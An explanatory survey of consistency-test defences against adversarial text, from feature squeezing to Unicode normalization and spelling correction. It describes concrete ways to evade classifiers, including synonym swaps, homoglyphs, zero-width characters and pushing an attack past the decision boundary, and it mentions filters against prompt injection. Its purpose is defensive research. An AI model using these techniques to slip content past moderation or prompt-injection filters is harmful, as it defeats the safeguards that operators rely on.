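# Detecting adversarial text by transforming the input and comparing the classifier's predictions

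## Adversarial text and the test of comparing predictions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Chatbot companies place them in front of a language model to catch prompt injection, which is text written to make the model ignore its operator's instructions. In all of these settings, some writers want the classifier to fail. They can alter a message so that it still means the same thing to a person but the classifier puts it in a different category. Researchers call the altered message an adversarial example and the attacked program the target classifier.

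In one family of defences, the defender corrects a message's spelling, swaps or deletes some of its words, or rewrites it entirely. The defender then classifies both versions and treats a large disagreement between the two results as a sign of tampering.

### What a text classifier outputs

Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute a number with no fixed range, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of category i. The label is the category with the highest probability. If a film-review classifier computes a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the label is "positive". The label changes only when another category becomes the most probable, but almost any edit to the text changes the probabilities a little,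 and attackers and defenders both exploit these small changes.

### What makes a text adversarial

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, count an adversarial example as successful if the classifier labels the original text correctly, it gives the altered text a different label, and the two texts satisfy a list of constraints under which they count as indistinguishable. The constraints stand in for a human reader, since nobody can consult one thousands of times during a search. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, want people to give the altered text the original label, judge that its meaning is unchanged, and find it natural English. Their program approximates these judgments with a part-of-speech check and a similarity score from a second neural network.

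An attacker can alter characters, words or whole sentences. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, change "heart" to "herat" in the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, replace "perfect" with "spotless" in the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor". This moves a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language network from Google, from 99% positive to 100% negative. In an invented sentence-level example, an attacker might rewrite "The plot dragged and I left early" as "I was out of the cinema before the end, so slowly did the story move", which changes almost every word but expresses the same opinion of the film.

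Research has focused on the smaller edits. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers only changes to individual tokens, on the grounds that these are the main type of attack. Yoo and colleagues built their benchmark for detectors from word-level attacks.

### How the benchmark attacks search

A text of n words with k possible substitutes for each has (k+1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions, according to *Searching for a Search Method* (2020). A twenty-word text with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion, so attackers take shortcuts. The four attacks that recur in the literature all use roughly the same shortcut. The attacker sends altered copies of the text to the classifier, uses the scores to find the words that most affect the prediction, and then edits those words in order of influence. Three of the four attacks are synonym substitutions,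 which replace single words with near-synonyms until the label changes.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS. For each word, PWWS collects synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how much that probability drops when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word. It ranks the words by multiplying the drop from the chosen synonym by the saliency (after a softmax across all the words), then replaces them one at a time in that order until the label changes. On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of a recurrent network from 84.86% to 2.00% while replacing 3.38% of the words.

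TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the classifier's prediction. Starting with the most influential word, it takes up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors made for finding synonyms, discards those that have the wrong part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original, and tries the rest. If any flip the label, the program returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label the most and moves on to the next word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and takes substitutes that fit the context from BERT's own predictions for each position. It also stops at the first success. Against a BERT classifier with 90.9% accuracy on IMDB, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words,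 using 1,134 queries per review. BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review.

DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells the words that most influence the classifier's prediction by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats most misspelt words as unknown, so it loses the evidence they carried. With at most 30 edits per message, DeepWordBug reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email from 96.4% to 25.8%.

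The published version of DeepWordBug makes edits up to a fixed limit and returns the result without checking whether the classifier's prediction has changed. The version in TextAttack, the software library of Morris and colleagues, stops when the prediction changes, because every search in TextAttack runs until it succeeds or exhausts its options. TextAttack's version of PWWS also differs from the original, in that it omits the step in which Ren and colleagues replace names of people and places. Since Yoo and colleagues, among others, generate their attacks with this library, an attack's name in a table of results does not always refer to the published algorithm.

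The stopping rule matters for detection because a search that halts at the first wrong label does nothing more to raise the classifier's confidence in that label, so the resulting text may lie close to the boundary where the label changes. Ren and colleagues show a news item that moves from "business" to "science and technology" after one swap, with a confidence of only 33.81% in a task with four categories. But in another of their news items, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" gives the wrong label a confidence of 86.66%, and the "spotless" sentence ended at 100%. These are individual examples rather than averages, but they show that an attack that stops early does not always end near the boundary.

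### The consistency test

Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier computes for an input x, and let T be a transformation: a change that the defender makes to the text and expects to leave its true label alone. The defender computes a score

s(x) = d( f(x), f(T(x)) )

and flags x as adversarial if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The distance d may be the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists (the L1 distance), or the fall in the probability of the first label. The crudest choice is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Where T involves chance, the defender can draw several transformed copies and average the scores or take a vote. Xu, Evans and Qi's image detector, feature squeezing, is the model for the text versions.

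Suppose T replaces less common words with common synonyms and happens to turn "spotless" back into "perfect". The probabilities for positive and negative go from (0.00, 1.00) to (0.99, 0.01), an L1 distance of 1.98 out of a maximum of 2. For an untouched review, T might move them from (0.97, 0.03) to (0.93, 0.07), a distance of 0.08. Any threshold between 0.08 and 1.98 separates the two texts.

In practice the defender sets τ by running the test on a few thousand genuine messages. If a 5% false alarm rate is tolerable, τ is the value that only 5% of their scores exceed. This step requires no adversarial examples, so the defender can do it without knowing what the next attack will look like.

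The test rests on two assumptions. The first is that the transformation T doesn't change the classifier's predictions on clean text. This assumption fails when T changes the text's meaning, for example by deleting the "not" from a short review or replacing a technical term with an everyday word that means something else. It also fails for clean text that the classifier originally labeled with low confidence.

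The second assumption is that the classifier's prediction on adversarial text changes under T. One reason to expect this is that the attacker searched for a particular combination of words on which the classifier errs, and it may not err on another wording of the same content. A clean text usually contains several cues for its label, so losing one is less likely to change the prediction. The assumption fails if T leaves the decisive edits untouched (a spelling corrector would not change "spotless") or if the attacker has moved the text so far past the decision boundary that moderate changes do not bring it back.

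A defender cannot easily make both assumptions more reliable at once, because a T that rewrites messages more drastically undoes more adversarial edits but also changes more predictions on clean text. The methods differ largely in their choice of T.

### Detecting an attack and repairing the prediction

Detection means deciding whether someone has tampered with an input, and repair means giving the input its correct label despite the tampering. A transformation can be used for both, since the defender can also take the label from f(T(x)) as the answer, but one can succeed when the other fails. With four news categories, for example, T may move an attacked article from one wrong label to another, so the test detects the attack but the repair fails. T may also restore the correct label while changing the probabilities too little to cross τ, so the test misses the attack.

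A defender who sends every message through T and uses only the second label will misclassify the clean messages that T spoils. If the second label replaces the first only after a flag, most clean messages keep their original prediction. Yoo and colleagues argue that some applications should discard flagged texts instead of correcting them. A company that measures customer opinion from thousands of reviews wants the views of its customers, so an attacker's review is useless to it even with the correct label.

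### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual distinctions between attacks. An evasion attack alters the input to a fixed classifier, while a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. Consistency tests address evasion. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The four benchmark attacks are black-box, though their usual form requires probabilities or logits. The search for an adversarial input is harder but still possible when a service returns only the label.

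The most important distinction for a detector is between static and adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker takes the detector into account when designing or searching for a text, while a static attacker does not. Against a consistency test, an adaptive attacker needs to add only one condition to the search, which is that s(x′) stays below τ for a text x′ that the classifier mislabels. If the transformation T is fixed and the attacker can run it, they can check this condition at every step. If T is random, they must average over many draws, which takes more queries.

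Yoo and colleagues tried a mild version of this. Their detector flags texts that lie in unusual regions of the classifier's internal features, so they let TextFooler continue past the boundary, towards the wrong category, up to a set threshold. On IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier, the detector's AUROC (a summary score with a maximum of 100) fell from 97.7 to 94.7. The score of FGWS, a rival detector that replaces rare words, rose slightly to 87.9. This rise is poor evidence that FGWS withstands adaptive attackers, because the modified attack was designed against a different detector and changed more words, which may well have given FGWS more to detect.

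### Measuring a detector

Take an invented test with 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 800 of 900, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, here 84.2%. It depends on the proportions of clean and adversarial texts, which are rarely equal in deployment. Yoo and colleagues define the true positive rate with the formula for precision, but their figures fit the usual definition.

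All of these values are measured at a single threshold τ. If the defender lowers τ, both rates rise. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and it equals the probability that a random adversarial text gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a defender would choose. On short film reviews under TextFooler, Yoo and colleagues report an AUROC of 79.8% for a simple statistical detector and 73.6% for FGWS. At a false positive rate of 10%, however, the statistical detector caught 33.3% of the attacks and FGWS caught 60.8%.

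Restored accuracy is the share of adversarial texts that the classifier labels correctly after the transformation. If it labels 700 of the 1,000 adversarial texts correctly, restored accuracy is 70%, regardless of how many the detector flags. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it flipped about 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

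The composition of the test set also affects the result. In their main experiments, Yoo and colleagues count only successful attacks as adversarial and discard the failures. They concede that a real attacker without access to the classifier would send failed attacks too. Some researchers draw the clean and attacked texts from separate samples, while others include each original alongside its altered version.

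### What a defender can do with a flag

Gao and colleagues name two obvious targets for such attacks, and hence two places to use a detector: spam filtering, and comment moderation with services such as Google's Perspective API, which scores messages for toxicity. In both, as with filters in front of language models, the attacker nearly always wants a harmful message to be classified as harmless. The defender can therefore test only the messages that the classifier labels harmless, and flag a message only if the classifier labels its transformed copy harmful.

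How a flagged text should be handled depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An analyst of product reviews can discard flagged texts with little harm. A moderator can hold a comment until a person has read it, and an email provider can move a message to the spam folder, where the recipient may still find it. A chatbot operator has to answer within seconds and will more likely refuse the request, ask the user to rephrase it, or pass it to a slower, more robust classifier. A visible refusal also helps an attacker, who can resubmit variants until one gets through.

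## Feature squeezing, the image detector that text methods adapted

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed the detector that text methods later adapted. They observed that image classifiers accept far more distinct inputs than the task needs, which gives an attacker room to search for changes that fool the classifier. A greyscale pixel can take 256 values and a colour pixel about 16 million, yet people easily recognise most black-and-white pictures. The detector merges many inputs into one, so that a picture and its slightly altered copies become the same picture, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after this merging. Other researchers had broken an earlier version by the time the work appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2018.

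### Two ways to squeeze an image

Xu and colleagues used three standard image datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories).

One squeezer reduces the number of bits that encode each colour. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. To keep i bits, the squeezer multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With a single bit, values below 0.5 become black and the rest become white. Raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 then has no effect, because both values round to 0. On MNIST, the one-bit squeezer lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.43% to 99.33%. Against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that spreads small changes over many pixels, it raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Against another of their attacks, which makes drastic changes to a few pixels, accuracy stayed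 at 0%, because a pixel changed from black to white stays white after rounding.

The other squeezer smooths the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks but keeps the edges of objects. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter raised accuracy under the few-pixel attack from 0% to at least 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. For colour images, feature squeezing also uses non-local means, which averages similar-looking patches from a wider area.

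The feature squeezing paper advises against using a squeezer without comparing the classifier's predictions on the original and squeezed images. An attacker could build an image from pixels of 0.49 and 0.51, which a person sees as plain grey, and the one-bit filter would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker had chosen. A system that used only the squeezed copy would classify that picture. The comparison would probably catch this, because the classifier would receive a grey image as the original and a sharp picture as the squeezed copy.

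### The joint score

A defender does not know which kind of attack will come, so Xu and colleagues run several squeezers T₁, T₂, … and keep the largest disagreement:

s(x) = maxₖ ‖ f(x) − f(Tₖ(x)) ‖₁

Suppose a two-category classifier computes (0.56, 0.44) for an image, (0.52, 0.48) after colour reduction and (0.05, 0.95) after smoothing. The L1 distances from the original prediction are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, and the joint score is the larger of the two, 1.02. Averaging would have given 0.55, diluting the result from the one squeezer that exposed the image. The drawback of taking the maximum is that it also selects whichever squeezer does the most damage to a clean image.

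The L1 score has a weakness when there are only two categories. In the same example, where the prediction before squeezing is (0.56, 0.44), the score cannot exceed 1.12, which it reaches if the squeezed prediction is (0, 1). A two-category detector with the threshold that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, 1.1402, could never flag this input. This hardly mattered for their images, which had ten or more categories, but it matters more for spam or sentiment, where an attack that stops at the first wrong label may leave the text close to the decision boundary.

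### Results against static attacks

The authors took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and generated adversarial versions with ten attacks on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. They set the threshold on half of the data so that at most 5% of the clean images exceeded it, then measured performance on the other half.

| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
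|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 400. Squeezing barely affects predictions on clean digits, but in the colour collections it moved the prediction for about one clean picture in twenty by more than 1.1, on a scale that ends at 2. The false positive rate on ImageNet was also above its target. Setting the threshold required no adversarial examples, but choosing the squeezers did, because the authors tried several combinations and kept the one that detected these attacks best. The table may therefore overstate how well the detector would perform against an unfamiliar attack.

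The detection rate also depends on how many false alarms the defender can accept. When the authors lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to match a rival detector, they caught 61.88% of successful attacks. In a companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a weaker CIFAR-10 classifier with 78.3% accuracy. With a single median filter and a threshold chosen for overall accuracy, they flagged 95.27% of attacks but also 20.27% of clean images. They attribute the false alarms to the classifier, whose predictions on many clean images were already unstable.

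Detection rates varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 98% and 100% of the examples from the Carlini and Wagner attacks, then the most advanced available, but only 20.8% of those from the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that changes every pixel in a single step. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older attack escapes because it makes larger changes. In a companion note, they had already remarked that squeezing easily defeats the newer attacks partly because those attacks change the image as little as possible. An attacker could therefore try to evade the detector by changing the image slightly more than necessary.

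### Attackers who know about the squeezers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one, and feature squeezing was one of their test cases. Their attack adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards an error. To beat smoothing, they treated the median filter as part of the classifier. Colour rounding was harder to attack because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the search no direction. They therefore left rounding out of the search, checked at each step whether the rounded copy also fooled the classifier, and restarted many times from random variations of the image.

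The attack succeeded on every image they tried, about 100 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so turning n pixels from black to white gives √n. On MNIST, fooling an unprotected classifier took an average distortion of 1.38, equivalent to flipping about two of the 784 pixels. One-bit colour raised this to 3.86 (about 15 pixels) and the combined detector to 4.76 (about 23). A 3×3 median filter alone did not raise it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average joint score of 0.168, which made them less suspicious to the detector on average than the clean images, at 0.225.

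He and colleagues had attacked an early version of the detector with a threshold of 0.3076. In the published paper, Xu and colleagues ran the same attack code against their own MNIST classifier and the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. They also tried a randomized defence, in which the cutoff between black and white varies around 0.5, and an attacker who prepares for it by fooling the cutoffs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The attack success rates were:

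| Condition | Any wrong digit | Next digit up | Least likely digit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cutoff, no pixel changed by more than 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attacker prepares for three cutoffs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The authors mainly emphasise the limit of 0.3, arguing that without a limit an attacker can always force an error by making the digit unrecognisable. Many of the successful images did look strange. The attack also took about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times as long as the original.

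Their reply is sound for MNIST, but the reasoning applies less well to colour photographs. A pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 cannot cross the cutoff of 0.5 with a change of 0.3. Handwritten digits consist mostly of such pixels, so the one-bit copy hardly changes and the classifier still classifies it correctly. Colour photographs contain many intermediate shades, and rounding to five bits leaves much less margin. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on colour images because they lacked a version of non-local means that the attack could use. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) mention a related defence that maps pixels to a few fixed values, which also worked on MNIST but generalised poorly to CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues concede that feature squeezing "is not immune to adversarial adaptation" and claim only that it makes the attacker's task considerably harder.

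Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, found that attackers could evade the detector without a search tailored to it, by changing one setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The setting, κ, is how far the logit of the wrong category must exceed the others before the search counts as successful. Xu and colleagues had set it to 10. Sharma and Chen raised it and kept the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds. On MNIST, the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 64% at 30 and 87% at 40. For EAD, a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the share rose from 24% to 95% and 97% at the same settings. On CIFAR-10, both attacks reached 100% at κ = 70.

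The search pushed the image so far into the wrong category that squeezing could not return it to the original one, and it did this without using the detector. Yoo and colleagues later adapted the idea to text by letting TextFooler continue past the decision boundary.

Sharma and Chen describe the distortion in the EAD images as minimal. In the successful MNIST images at κ = 30, however, the most-changed pixel changed by 0.957 on average, well beyond the limit of 0.3. Total distortion averaged 3.26, less than He and colleagues had needed. A cap on the change to any one pixel therefore rules these images out, though a person judging the digit's legibility by eye might well accept them.

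### From pixels to words

The comparison, the threshold from clean data and the maximum over several transformations all carry over to text unchanged, but the squeezers do not. Rounding works on images because nearby numbers stand for nearby shades. A computer also stores words as numbers, but these are arbitrary positions in a list, so rounding one to its neighbour might turn "film" into "tax". Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, make the same point about malware detectors that read the sequence of requests a program sends to the operating system. Nobody can add 0.001 to a request to write a file; they can only replace it with a different request.

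Smoothing also fails on text. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so their median is a fair guess at the one in the middle, but it is hard to tell from the words on either side of "spotless" which word the author originally used. This is a serious loss because smoothing was the squeezer that dealt with few-pixel attacks on images, and a synonym substitution attack resembles those in making large changes at a few positions.

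A single word can also matter far more than a single pixel. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an earlier attack with a review in which "best movie" becomes "worst movie". A human reader would change the label too, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, but a defender's transformation can make the same kind of swap and change the meaning of a clean review. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), readers usually notice even small changes to a text. Text also has no counterpart to the limit of 0.3 per pixel that Xu and colleagues relied on, because a word has either changed or it hasn't.

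Rosenberg and colleagues also merge inputs, but choose which to merge by the contexts they occur in. They give every symbol a vector, so that symbols with similar contexts lie close together, and repeatedly merge the closest pair until the vocabulary shrinks to a chosen size. The original symbol nearest the centre of each group then replaces every symbol in that group. For example, the method merges HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW, two nearly identical Windows functions for sending a web request, so an attacker gains nothing by switching to the one that the classifier scores as less suspicious. The detector compares the classifier's scores before and after merging, and uses the largest difference in the training data as its threshold.

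Rosenberg and colleagues tested this only on malware, with fewer than 400 kinds of request, and left language to future work. Applying it to language is a large step because they assume that nearby vectors have similar meanings, but "best" and "worst" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors can be close together.

Jones and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when English words are merged. Their defence against typos groups words that a single slip could turn into the same string, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", and trains the classifier on text in which each word is replaced by the most common member of its group. It does not compare predictions, but it faces the same conflict, which they describe as one between stability (altered copies should map to the same encoding) and fidelity (different sentences should remain distinct). Average accuracy on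 clean text across six language tasks fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, whereas the one-bit filter on MNIST had lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. With the typo defence, the classifier was right on 71.3% of texts whatever combination of the permitted typos an attacker chose.

Discrete inputs also make things harder for attackers. Rosenberg et al. expect adaptive attacks to be harder against malware detectors, partly because the altered program must still run. Discrete inputs protect text classifiers only weakly, because TextFooler and similar attacks already search by trying candidates and checking the result, which is how He et al. got past colour rounding.

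Any squeezer for text therefore needs a rule that arithmetic can't supply for deciding which strings mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues give the example of correcting spelling before a toxicity filter runs. Character normalization, which maps lookalike symbols to one standard letter, is the closest equivalent to rounding a colour. Frequency-based substitution replaces rare words with common synonyms.

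## Normalizing characters and spelling

Normalization converts a message to a standard form, with one character code for each letter and conventional spelling, before the classifier processes it. Most of the variants it merges look the same to a reader.

### One word in several encodings

Before a neural classifier processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. A common word such as "scope" is usually a single token. If someone changes one character, the tokenizer has to split the word into fragments, and the classifier can't use much of what it learned about "scope". The splits below are illustrative, because tokenizers differ and some discard invisible characters automatically.

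| Version of "scope" | Tokens | Step that restores the word |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | scope | None needed |
| Cyrillic о in place of Latin o | sc + о + pe | Mapping of confusable characters |
| Full-width letters (ｓｃｏｐｅ) | ｓ + ｃ + ｏ + ｐ + ｅ | Compatibility normalization |
| Invisible character after "sco" | sco + (invisible) + pe | Removal of invisible characters |
| Two letters swapped (scpoe) | sc + po + e | Spelling correction |
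| Spaces between letters (s c o p e) | s + c + o + p + e | None of the usual steps |

Look-alike letters and invisible characters split words into extra tokens. In *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written web text, normalization cut the average length of documents with look-alike letters from 489 tokens to 327, and that of documents with invisible characters from 506 to 279.

### The Unicode steps

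The Unicode standard gives every character a code number. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalents are the same character stored in different ways, such as "é" as one code number or as "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalents may look different but represent the same underlying character. The normalization form NFC merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds. NFKC therefore turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, the joined "ﬁ" into "fi", circled and superscript digits into plain digits, and "¼" into "1/4". Neither form changes text made up only of ASCII characters, which are the basic unaccented letters, digits and punctuation marks.

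NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic "о" to the Latin "o", because it is a separate letter and not a variant. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters defeated a detector of machine-written text in 41% of attempts, and NFKC did not change this rate. A table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. The detector was still not usable, because at its default threshold it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-generated.

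The standard source for such a table is Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). For text that runs from left to right, it computes a "skeleton" of a string in four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a base letter and separate accents.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which represents everything that looks like it.
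4. Split the accents again, in case the replacements introduced new accented letters.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. "Scope" in Latin letters has the same skeleton as a version typed entirely in Cyrillic. A simpler method, checking for mixed alphabets, would miss the Cyrillic version because all its letters come from one alphabet.

The Unicode Consortium designed the skeleton for comparing strings and warns against displaying it. The skeleton can also damage ordinary text that a defender passes to a classifier. For example, it changes the digit 1 to a lower-case l, so "11" becomes "ll". In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared the full table with a hand-picked one of 47 pairs, using nine detectors of AI-written text. The full table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while the short one removed only 61.8%. But the short table, together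 with the other cleaning steps, restored detection to 86% to 104% of its level on unaltered text. The full table did not restore detection, and it made four of the detectors flag more unaltered human writing as AI-written.

The order of the steps also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo reports that Unicode's confusables table lists about 6,565 characters, and that NFKC converts 31 of them differently than the table does.

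Removing invisible characters is simpler. The program deletes zero-width spaces, marks that control text direction, and similar codes. After an attack that inserted zero-width characters, Shill and Nandi recovered 97% of documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space restored 90% to 100% of normal detection after an attack that added extra spaces between words. It does not rejoin words whose letters are separated by single spaces, such as "s c o p e".

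A defender also has to decide whether to normalize the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, first cleaned both the training texts and the texts to be classified. It later trained on raw text and cleaned only the texts to be classified, because cleaning the training set had erased the altered examples the classifier could learn from.

### Correcting misspellings

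The Unicode steps cannot repair "scpoe", which contains only ordinary letters. A spelling corrector has to guess the intended word, and before large language models, researchers trained dedicated networks to do this. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places one in front of a sentiment classifier. The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "scope" and "scpoe" have the same representation. A recurrent network predicts the intended word from this representation and the surrounding words.

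The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling a word it does not recognise: leaving it unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second network trained on a larger set of reviews with about 78,000 distinct words. Their attacker could add, drop, swap or replace letters inside a word but not at either end. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a BERT classifier on short film reviews. Adversarial training, a rival defence, continues the classifier's training on attacked examples.

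| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Off-the-shelf spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unknown words with "a" was a better defence than using the second network, even though it corrected spelling less accurately. In heavily misspelt text, the system got 10.6% of words wrong with "a" and 6.9% with the second network. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which is the number of distinct outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word in every permitted way, divided by the number of misspellings tried. Turning every unrecognised misspelling into "a" leaves the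 attacker fewer outputs to choose from.

Jones and colleagues took this further and stopped trying to recover the intended word. They choose their groups of easily confused words to maximise γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab, where

Stab = −Σ ρ(w)·|B(w)|

Fid = −Σ ρ(w)·‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, |B(w)| is the number of different encodings its typos can produce, v(w) is a vector identifying the word, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its group. The stability term, Stab, penalises common words whose typos fall into different groups. The fidelity term, Fid, penalises groups that merge several common words. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

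Jones and colleagues let the attacker put one typo in every word, which gives the average short film review about 10⁹⁷ variants. Under a limited search of such variants, BERT with the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues averaged 35.3% accuracy across six tasks, down from 78.2% on clean text. The grouped encodings guarantee 71.3%, about twice as much. Jones and colleagues could calculate this figure exactly because the variants share so few encodings. For 66% of the film reviews, all permitted variants have the same encoding. Some later defences for language models instead add random character noise to copies of a prompt and take a vote.

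### The gap between raw and normalized text

A defender can run the usual consistency test on a message x and its normalized copy N(x) by comparing f(x) with f(N(x)). Most correctly spelled English passes through NFKC and a good corrector unchanged, so its score is exactly zero and even a low threshold causes few false alarms. The defender can also measure how much the text changed instead of comparing predictions. This signal is cruder because it treats a Cyrillic letter and a joined "ﬁ" copied from a PDF as similarly tiny edits, even though an attacker will have placed the Cyrillic letter where it affects the prediction.

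Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, give measurements of this textual change to the classifier as extra input. Their task is to detect AI-written text, and they call the method perturbation-invariant feature engineering. It normalizes the text and computes a discrepancy vector from five comparisons between the raw and normalized versions:

- the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning
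- Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that separate them
- the Jaccard index, the overlap between their vocabularies
- BLEU, a score for shared word sequences
- word error rate, the proportion of words that differ

The classifier, a network called ModernBERT, receives this vector along with the raw text. Nobody tells it which texts are attacked. It learns during training how the discrepancies relate to the label "human" or "AI". Teja and colleagues compared it with a ModernBERT hardened by adversarial training, at thresholds that flag 1% of human texts:

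| Attack | AI texts caught, adversarial training | AI texts caught, discrepancy vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0% | 94.8% |
| Synonym replacement | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed sentence-level attacks | 48.8% | 82.6% |

The gain on look-alike letters is expected from the design, but the gain on paraphrases is puzzling. A fluent paraphrase contains no strange characters or misspellings, so a normalizer should change little and the discrepancy vector should resemble that of clean text. Teja and colleagues attribute the gain to the comparison with the normalized form, but they did not test the components separately, so another difference between the two models may be responsible.

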